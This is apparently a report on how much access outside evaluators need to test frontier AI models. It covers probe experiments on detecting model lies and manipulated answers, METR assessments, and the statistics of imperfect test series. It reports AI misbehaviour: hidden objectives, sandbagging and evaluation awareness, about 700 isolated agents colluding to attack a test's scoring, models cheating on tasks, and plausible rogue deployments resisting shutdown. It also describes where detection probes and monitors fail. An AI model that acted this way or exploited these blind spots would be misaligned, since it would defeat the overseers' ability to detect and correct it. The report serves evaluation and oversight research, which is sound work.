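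| Set-up for users | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings and the settings for generating text | Design of the software around the model |
| Internal tests | Assertions about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Design and measured accuracy | The filters themselves, and the data used to train refusals |

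The three access levels follow these grades only loosely. AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1, because Charnock and colleagues found no company that had gone further. An evaluator with "substantial information" at AL2 can therefore still know rather little about what the model learned from. AL1 already includes more information about safeguards than the minimal grade, since evaluators under the European code have to judge whether safeguards work.

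An evaluator who knows that the training data contained many papers on a class of pathogens can write tests about those pathogens. One who reads the internal reports can check whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the company tested it badly. Full reports can also show that a company tested its model only with the safeguards on, which understates the risk if someone bypasses them.

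An evaluator can't determine what a model can do from documents alone. The model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous, and an evaluator who sees only what the company chose to share can't be sure that nothing is missing. By sharing documents, the company also risks revealing data selection methods that rivals could copy and sets of prompts that have defeated its safeguards.

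In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the team limited to ordinary access through an interface did not. This is good evidence that deeper access can determine whether evaluators find a hidden objective. But the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more, and a company that gave its evaluators only one could not count on the same outcome.

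### When can more queries replace deeper access?

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another, as when a company offers evaluators more queries instead of access to the model's internals. They argue that a backdoor may be very hard to find from the outside, even with the full training data. But they accept that richer information or deeper access can partly make up for a short test.

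Goyal and colleagues studied such trade-offs on three tasks by varying three resources together: depth of access, number of queries, and computing power. The auditor in each experiment was a probe, which the researchers trained on examples with known answers and scored on new ones. They measured computing power by the probe's size and ran every combination of resources 64 times with different random choices.

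**Fairness gaps.** The auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two classes, on made-up data. They rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training so that the classifiers ranged from fair to very unfair. The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups:

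gap = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the prediction for case x, A marks the group, and E stands for the average. The probe used 4 to 100 queries for each estimate, half from each group.

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A bigger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the auditor was quite accurate from the predictions alone. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. The auditor's main problem is having too few outputs, which seeing inside the model does little to fix.

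**Manipulated answers.** In this task, the auditor sends a query and the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different query. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers. To make each substitute hard to spot, they chose the most similar case that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average. Access to hidden layers (stages of computation inside the model) then added 0.06 for the layer nearest the output, almost nothing for the middle layer, and 0.05 for the layer nearest the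 input. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the auditor could see inside the model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

An auditor can't tell from a yes-or-no answer which question produced it, so collecting more answers didn't help. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it keeps traces of the query that later layers lose. Even so, the average score rose only to about 0.7, though that average includes the smallest budgets. The developer in this experiment also handed over real activations from the wrong query. Goyal and colleagues note that an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples to catch a developer that invented its activations.

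**Lies by language models.** The most realistic task used four existing models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). Each model answered about 450 true-or-false questions several times, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and reply but not the instructions, and was trained on between 100 and 3,000 labelled exchanges.

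Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of exchanges from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the auditor had no hidden layers and about 0.06 when it had some. On average, the probe scored slightly higher with 100 exchanges and one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 exchanges and no hidden layers (0.90). With that layer and 3,000 exchanges, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 exchanges to learn from.

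Full access also helped more on Mistral than on Gemma. Given only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Mistral was also the only model on which extra exchanges could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator who set an access requirement after studying Gemma might require too little access to Mistral.

These scores look much worse when the kind of lie changes. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on three other kinds:

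- denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose
- giving such a user a different answer from the usual one
- claiming the opposite of the model's established description of itself

With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. When Llama and Mistral gave harmful users a different answer, the probes did no better than guessing. More data often made the results worse, apparently because the probes learned features specific to their training examples. On this kind of lie, deeper access also lowered the score slightly.

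The lower figure is more relevant to evaluators because they don't know in advance what form sandbagging will take, and denying dangerous knowledge is close to what a sandbagging model might do. Getting more data for this task also means finding more exchanges in which someone already knows whether the model lied, and these are much harder to obtain than extra queries.

More queries can thus replace deeper access when the outputs already contain the answer and the evaluator only needs to average out the noise, as should be true when measuring how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests. More queries cannot replace deeper access when someone has arranged for the outputs to look normal. Detecting a language model's lies is an intermediate case, because a false reply usually leaves some trace in the text but a clearer one in the activations.

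Goyal and colleagues are cautious about generalizing these results because other auditing methods might do better with the same resources, two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the language models came from a benchmark rather than a real audit. They also didn't test access to weights or training data, which the winning team in the auditing game had. They call resources that can replace each other "fungible". They disagree with Charnock and colleagues less than this word suggests, because the two papers mostly consider different tasks. Measuring a fairness gap is a counting problem, while finding a backdoor requires the right query or a look inside the model.

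### Is white-box access worth the risk?

Apollo Research makes the strongest demand, arguing that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. For tests of loss of control, it wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, the model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It reasons that safety training may teach a model to hide a bad motive without removing it, and that activations are harder to disguise than words.

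The Mythos Preview figures support this argument well, since Anthropic could not have found from the outputs that the model was aware of being tested when it didn't write this down. The o3 experiment is weaker support for white-box access. It shows that awareness of a test changes behaviour, but the researchers only needed to edit the model's reasoning, which is a smaller concession than giving access to its activations. Apollo's business is testing models, so it also benefits from deeper access. And it gives no direct experimental evidence that activations will stay informative as developers train models in new ways.

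Other experiments favour black-box testing. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator different sets of tools to find hidden behaviours in 56 models, each of which had one of 14 such behaviours. The investigator did best with black-box tools and a second model that generated varied prompts, ahead of the white-box methods. Goyal and colleagues also cite work in which white-box probes for deception only weakly outperformed black-box ones. On this evidence, a company could reasonably argue that evaluators should make better use of the access they have before asking for more.

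But these results depend on how much the models reveal. In *How to train your model organism*, black-box auditors did best on models whose reasoning openly used the planted bias. Apollo is most worried about models that have learned to reveal little, and planted behaviours may be a poor guide to those. *How to train your model organism* also notes that an auditor with access to activations could almost certainly prompt the model and read its reasoning too, so the useful comparison is between black-box tools alone and black-box and white-box tools together.

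The diminishing returns from additional layers suggest a compromise. An evaluator worried that the model lies may get most of the benefit from a single hidden layer near the output, which the developer could supply through a controlled interface without releasing the weights. Layers closer to the input also matter if the worry is that the developer misreports, so a developer that chose which layers to reveal would control how well outsiders could check it. Mistral's results are a reason not to fix one number of layers for all models.

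Apollo's most persuasive proposal is parity. If a company uses a method in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it. One can accept this without settling how useful white-box methods are in general. Anthropic, for example, suppresses evaluation awareness to test its own model, so it evidently considers the results informative and would struggle to argue that an outsider would learn nothing from the same experiment.

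Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different objection in its title. Even if companies grant everything Apollo wants, access only gives an evaluator the chance to collect evidence. In the lie-detection study, for example, a probe with full access scored almost perfectly on one kind of lie and no better than chance on another. An evaluator who had tested only the first kind would have had no warning of the failure.

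More access also produces more material than people can read. Chen and colleagues note that evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in relied on AI agents to search the records for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this introduced limitations and biases. Testing is also expensive, with several agents costing tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on a single hacking benchmark. An evaluator with deep access but little money or time may get weaker evidence than one who ran a modest test properly.

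Even perfect measurements of a model would not cover the company developing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have detected the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need to work on site to examine such risks.

The table sets out what evaluators can conclude from each kind of access, assuming that they ran and scored the test properly.

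| Access | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model can do the task, or does misbehave, in the setting tested | It didn't do so with those prompts and tools; it may have refused, needed a better prompt, or held back |
| Word probabilities | The model gives a particular answer a measurable chance, even if that answer never appeared in a sample | That answer is unlikely after that prompt; other prompts and other wordings remain open |
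| Written reasoning | The model wrote that it was refusing, cheating or taking part in a test | It didn't write this down; it may still have acted on an unwritten motive |
| Rail-free version | The ability exists without the safeguards | Trained refusals probably don't explain the failure; poor prompting or sandbagging still might |
| Fine-tuning | Someone able to train the model can get this ability from it, though the training may have taught it | These examples and this method didn't work; others might |
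| Weights and activations | The model contains a pattern linked to lying or test awareness, or a response doesn't fit its query | The method didn't find the pattern it was looking for; an unfamiliar kind of deception may look different |
| Training data and internal results | The model had the chance to learn something dangerous, or the company's own tests found a problem | The documents supplied contain no sign of a problem; they may be incomplete, or the company may have tested badly |

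## What have later stages found that earlier stages missed?

In 2026 METR assessed AI companies with different levels of access, from reading a company's risk report to spending eleven weeks with its internal data. Several of these assessments dealt with related questions, so comparing them gives some idea of what deeper access adds.

| Published | Assessment by METR | What METR had to work with |
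|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other non-public material |
| 8 May | Review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report | The report and further non-public material |
| 19 May | Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information about their use |
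| 26 August | Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Six days at OpenAI, without being able to query the main model |
| 5 November | Study of research speed at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, scores of unreleased models and staff |

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November study examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR considers this a safety question because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors.

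Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the information Anthropic gave it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for its internal models, sample tasks, and historical data on how efficiently it trained the models. It also shared figures on computing power, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, plus staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR held about 15 interviews, which covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to hand over.

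Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. Their help probably saved weeks, but METR also learned to interpret the data partly from people whose work it was checking. The summary includes scores for unreleased models but doesn't mention any tests that METR ran on them. The study gave METR detailed information and plenty of time, but perhaps less access to the models than an ordinary pre-release test would.

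The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before October 2025)

The result was a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

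That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval. As Infobae explains, the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, for example, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

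Internal data were most useful for working out what caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and this would have been hard to establish from public information. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but considers this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose AI makes half the work on a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project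 then takes 54% as long, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. The polls and the index could therefore both be roughly right, but the polls alone are weak evidence of the company's overall speed.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it is not confident in that conclusion. Its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. A team with only two weeks might well have stopped at one of the earlier views, with no reason to suspect it was incomplete.

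### What the unreleased models changed

Outsiders usually judge the speed of progress from released models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, covers only public models and may skip some releases. Mowshowitz says that, judging from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

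METR could add models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. With their scores included, the results no longer suggest a single jump. The added scores also explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published in its Haiku 5.5 system card.

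The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, and 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. The change in pattern matters more. Progress would probably return to its old pace after a single jump, whereas a steeper trend could continue or get steeper still. The new evidence comes from a few models made by one company and scored on its own version of the index, and recent scores strongly affect the slope of a fitted line. The second digit of 1.9 therefore deserves little weight, but the unreleased models make the single-jump explanation considerably weaker.

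The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Public documents had revealed part of the change, and METR's access made it much harder to dismiss.

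### One claim in three versions

Anthropic's August risk report shows how a claim can change with the level of disclosure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares three versions of it:

| Version | Claim about the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public report | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | The central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2 |
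| METR's calculation | One of Anthropic's leading indicators, worked out from figures in the private report, implied 1.97 |

The three versions are technically consistent, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the public wording would fit a speed-up of 1.3 just as well, and readers couldn't tell how close to 2 the company thought it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's broader judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

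In Anthropic's defense, even in private it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. A "factor of 2" can also refer to different quantities. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast research would go without AI help. METR's figure of 1.9 compares current progress with past progress, whatever the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would bring the rate to about 1.7. So someone could accept METR's central figures for October and still maintain that AI had not quite doubled the pace. METR's ranges are too wide to settle this, and METR also considers the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling caused by AI.

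The August report covers events only up to 15 July (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*), and Models 3 and 4 finished training later. Part of the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" in August and "around twice" in November may therefore reflect real progress in between. The 1.97 figure is better evidence that the public wording left something out, because METR calculated it from the private version of the same report.

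### A threshold crossed while risk was low

METR published its review on the same day as the study. METR judged the risk from the mid-July models to be low but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These conclusions are compatible. A company sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger, to give itself time to prepare. Models that greatly speed up staff research could cross such a threshold and still be unable to do the most important work alone. METR heard from Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The disagreement is about whether the time to prepare had already begun.

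The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. When tests saturate, a company has to rely more on evidence such as internal research speed, which outsiders can't measure without its help.

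Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own view in November, went further than METR did in the review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing severe risks), it looks as if models have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She had evidence about newer models, while METR's conclusion in the review concerned the models of mid-July.

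Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic on 5 November. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not say whether the models had crossed a threshold. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its research speed, including where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Readers could then compare two interpretations of much the same data, though Anthropic would be judging whether it had reached the threshold in a policy it wrote itself.

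### What METR found from documents

Document reviews are much cheaper than an eleven-week study, and METR's review in May shows that they can be quite effective. Anthropic had argued in February that catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model was very low. METR found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited in support provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and the framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

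METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR's study found a speed-up of about this kind. The reviewers had identified this gap from the documents, but they needed internal data to measure the speed-up.

The review also relied on non-public evidence, which according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR during other collaborations. An evaluator new to Anthropic would have started with less evidence, so it is hard to say how well a typical document review would have done.

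In the March review of sabotage risk, documents and discussion led to a better report rather than the discovery of a dangerous capability. METR assessed a version of Anthropic's report dated 11 February and then another dated 3 March, and expected the public version to be updated to match the later one's content. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk. The improvement matters if others will rely on the report, but it adds little assurance about facts that Anthropic itself has overlooked.

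### Four companies in one month

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR studied whether AI agents working inside the companies that make them could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The study ran from 16 February to 16 March.

METR divided the question into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It used its own tests of the internal models and of public ones, information from the companies, and the findings of an employee who had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring.

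METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to detect and shut them down. It expected this robustness to increase substantially over the following months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

A standard pre-release test could not have supported this conclusion. Such a test can measure what a model can do, and perhaps how often it misbehaves, but opportunity depends on the company's permissions, monitoring and security. Two companies using equally capable models could therefore face quite different risks. For this reason, METR assessed companies rather than individual releases, and it considers periodic assessments of this kind much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at launch.

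Covering four companies made the findings less specific, however, because METR avoided inviting prominent comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. Readers learn that the danger was plausible in the industry but not which company was most exposed to it, even though the company with the weakest controls presumably needed the most scrutiny.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI began with a known incident, so METR and Redwood Research had to reconstruct what the agents had done and why, rather than establish whether the agents were capable of a break-in. METR published the results on 26 August.

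METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

An evaluator testing one copy of the model through an interface would have had little chance of discovering this, because the behaviour involved hundreds of agents in a setting OpenAI had built for its own tests. Access to the records was clearly more useful here than another week of ordinary questions would have been.

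But the investigators could not query the main model, which limits what they could say about motive. Records can show what the agents wrote while they acted, but to test an explanation, the investigators would want to put the model back into a similar situation, change one thing and see whether it behaved differently. For instance, if the agents were mainly interested in the scoring, removing the uncertainty about the scoring should have made an attack less likely. The investigators could not run that experiment, so their account of who took part is better supported than their account of why.

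### A measurement that access could not settle

Sometimes an evaluator tests a model and still can't produce a useful number. This happened in June 2026, when METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

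The lowest figure is about a day and a half of work for one person, and the highest is almost seven 40-hour weeks. Counting a cheated run as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Either choice is defensible, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task properly but might have done so if cheating had been impossible. Leaving out those runs doesn't solve the problem either, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest.

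The estimates differ so much partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. It has roughly the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If the curve is fairly flat, a moderate change in the success rate moves h a long way. Take an invented example in which b is 0.5 and we know only the success rate on eight-hour tasks:

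| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 54% | About 11 hours |
| 75% | 72 hours |
| 85% | About 257 hours |

Long tasks would help METR fit the curve more precisely, but its task set has too few of them, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that limit.

METR could identify cheated runs more accurately if it could read the model's full reasoning, and with more time it could repair the tasks and rerun them. But even with more access, it would still have to decide how to count cheated runs, and it would still lack long tasks that nobody has written. For a release decision, it is sensible to treat 11.3 hours as a cautious estimate of demonstrated skill and not as an upper limit.

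### Companies chose to take part

All of these assessments required the companies' consent, so it is risky to generalise from them. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could also leave unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing unwelcome results, the public would not necessarily know.

METR also acknowledges that its dependence on good working relationships with companies influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its willingness to contradict Anthropic in November is a good reason to take them seriously. But a company that expected a much worse result might never have invited METR to evaluate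 it.

It isn't obvious which way this selection biases the findings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's study, and evidence of rapid progress might appeal to investors even as it alarmed regulators. A company might also invite evaluators because it is unusually worried about its models. Both motives are reasons not to assume that other developers' research is speeding up at the same rate, though neither makes the findings false.

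Comparing the stages also doesn't isolate the effect of access, because METR carried out all of these assessments, often with knowledge from earlier ones, and the deepest study of Anthropic was also the latest. That study found more than the document review in May partly because there was more to find. To isolate the effect, a company would have to give two independent teams the same question about the same models at the same time, with different levels of access. The 2025 hidden-objective experiment did roughly this with a model that researchers had prepared for the purpose, but METR's 2026 assessments had no such comparison group.

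## How much does a series of imperfect tests miss?

Suppose a model has taken three different tests for a dangerous capability and none of them found it. How reassuring that is depends on how often each test misses a real capability and whether the tests tend to miss it in the same models.

A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a capability that is present, so a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses one dangerous model in five. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a model that lacks the capability. Evaluators can often reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, for instance by changing the score at which they treat a model as dangerous.

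### Chains and batteries

In a chain, a model goes on to the next test only if the previous one flagged it, and evaluators call it dangerous only if every test flags it. In a battery, every model takes every test and one flag is enough. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give formulas for both designs. Write s for each test's sensitivity and a for its false alarm rate:

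| | Chain of n tests | Battery of n tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ) |
| False alarm rate | a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ | 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ) |

These formulas assume that test results are independent among dangerous models and among harmless models. Within each group, knowing the result of one test does not help predict the result of another.

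If three tests each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and err independently, the chain detects 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of dangerous models, because it flags a model only when all three tests do. The battery misses a dangerous model only when all three tests miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, so it detects 99.2%.

The case for chains is that they save work and produce few false alarms. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and give each test a false alarm rate of 5%:

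| | Chain | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 51 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Harmless models flagged | Almost none | 128 of 900 |
| Tests run | About 1,190 | 3,000, or about 2,690 if testing stops at the first flag |

More than half of the battery's flags are wrong, and developers would soon learn to dispute them. For two tests of a rare disease, Böttcher and colleagues likewise favour the chain if the aim is to use few tests and trust a positive result. A negative result is more trustworthy from a battery. When the question is whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon, it matters most that a negative result is right, because a false alarm may mean only a few weeks of further testing.

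The order of the tests also matters in practice. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on neglected tropical diseases, explains that chains of this kind are already common elsewhere in public health, most notably for HIV. Testers typically start with a highly sensitive test, then use a more specific one, which can be more expensive, on the people it flags. The AI Security Institute's pilot tiers also kept the expensive work for last, but the institute described its first tier as having low accuracy. If that tier flagged only 60% of dangerous models, expert probing afterwards could not raise the share caught above 60%. Evaluators could set a low threshold for sending models to the second tier. They could also send a random sample of unflagged models there to estimate how many dangerous ones the first tier misses.

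A battery followed by a confirming test is another sensible compromise. Batteries don't always produce many false alarms. Böttcher and colleagues combined the published figures for three rapid Covid tests, whose sensitivities ranged from 68% to 75%. Counting a positive on any of the three as a positive result raised the sensitivity to 97.5%, with a false alarm rate of only 1.3%, because each test rarely gave a false alarm. But this calculation also assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

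### Tests that miss the same models

Tests of an AI model are unlikely to be fully independent. Three teams may use the same prompts, leave out the same tool or test the same version of the model, with its trained refusals. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among the cases it is meant to catch, those the first one missed.

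This effect can be large. Böttcher and colleagues examined nine antibody tests on samples from people with confirmed Covid. On average, a positive result on one test made a positive result on another 1.42 times as likely. Two independent tests with a sensitivity of 0.6, which is typical of the nine, would together detect 84% of cases. With that average dependence, they would detect 69%, and the second test would catch only 22% of the cases the first one missed.

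A study of a sheep disease, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives formulas that show where the lost detections go. If c is the covariance, a measure of how much the two tests agree beyond chance on infected animals, then

chain sensitivity = s₁s₂ + c

battery sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) − c

The chain's detection rate rises by exactly as much as the battery's falls. An evaluator who knows each test's sensitivity but not c can calculate only a range for each rate. With three tests of sensitivity 0.8, the chain detects between 40% and 80% of dangerous models. The battery detects between 80% and 100%, so at worst it does no better than a single test.

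A shared blind spot produces this kind of dependence. Suppose that 10% of dangerous models are invisible to all three tests, and that each test still has an overall sensitivity of 0.8. Each must then detect 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 88.9% of the visible ones, and the battery detects

0.9 × (1 − 0.111³) = 89.9%

of all dangerous models. Adding more tests of this kind can never take it above 90%.

Bayes' rule turns these figures into the chance that a model is dangerous after a run of clean results. If p is the chance before testing and m is the chance that every test misses a dangerous model, the new chance is pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p), assuming no false alarms. Starting from 10%:

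| Clean results | Independent tests | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 10 | About 1 in 90 million | 1.1% |

After three clean results, the remaining risk is about twelve times as high with the blind spot as without it. Three clean results look the same in both columns, so the evaluator can't tell which one applies. Even a one-in-ten chance that the blind spot exists raises the risk after three clean results to 0.19%, about double the figure for independent tests.

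An evaluator with time for a fourth test should therefore choose one that works differently. Another test of the same kind would barely change the 1.1%. A test that caught half of the models the first three tests cannot detect, and nothing else, would cut it to about 0.6%, even though its overall sensitivity would be only 5%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively found that the techniques shared many of the conditions in which they might fail. The comparison left out safety evaluations, so only the paper's reasoning and advice apply to tests, not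 its findings. The advice is to value a technique more highly if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

Using AI to test AI could make the problem worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Two evaluators who never communicate may still miss the same problems if both use the same model to write their tests and read the transcripts. No evaluator would detect a model that recognised every test and held back.

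### Failures too rare to show up

Some failures are hard to find because they are rare. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p shows that, after n clean runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the misbehavior rate is below about 3/n.

If an evaluator sees no failures in 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate near 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that the evaluator notices every failure. Trying ten prompts 30 times each also produces 300 runs, but the results are much better evidence about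 those ten prompts than about the thousands that users will write.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues show how much a single try can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the training. They first took one answer per request, built from the model's most probable words, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

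| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

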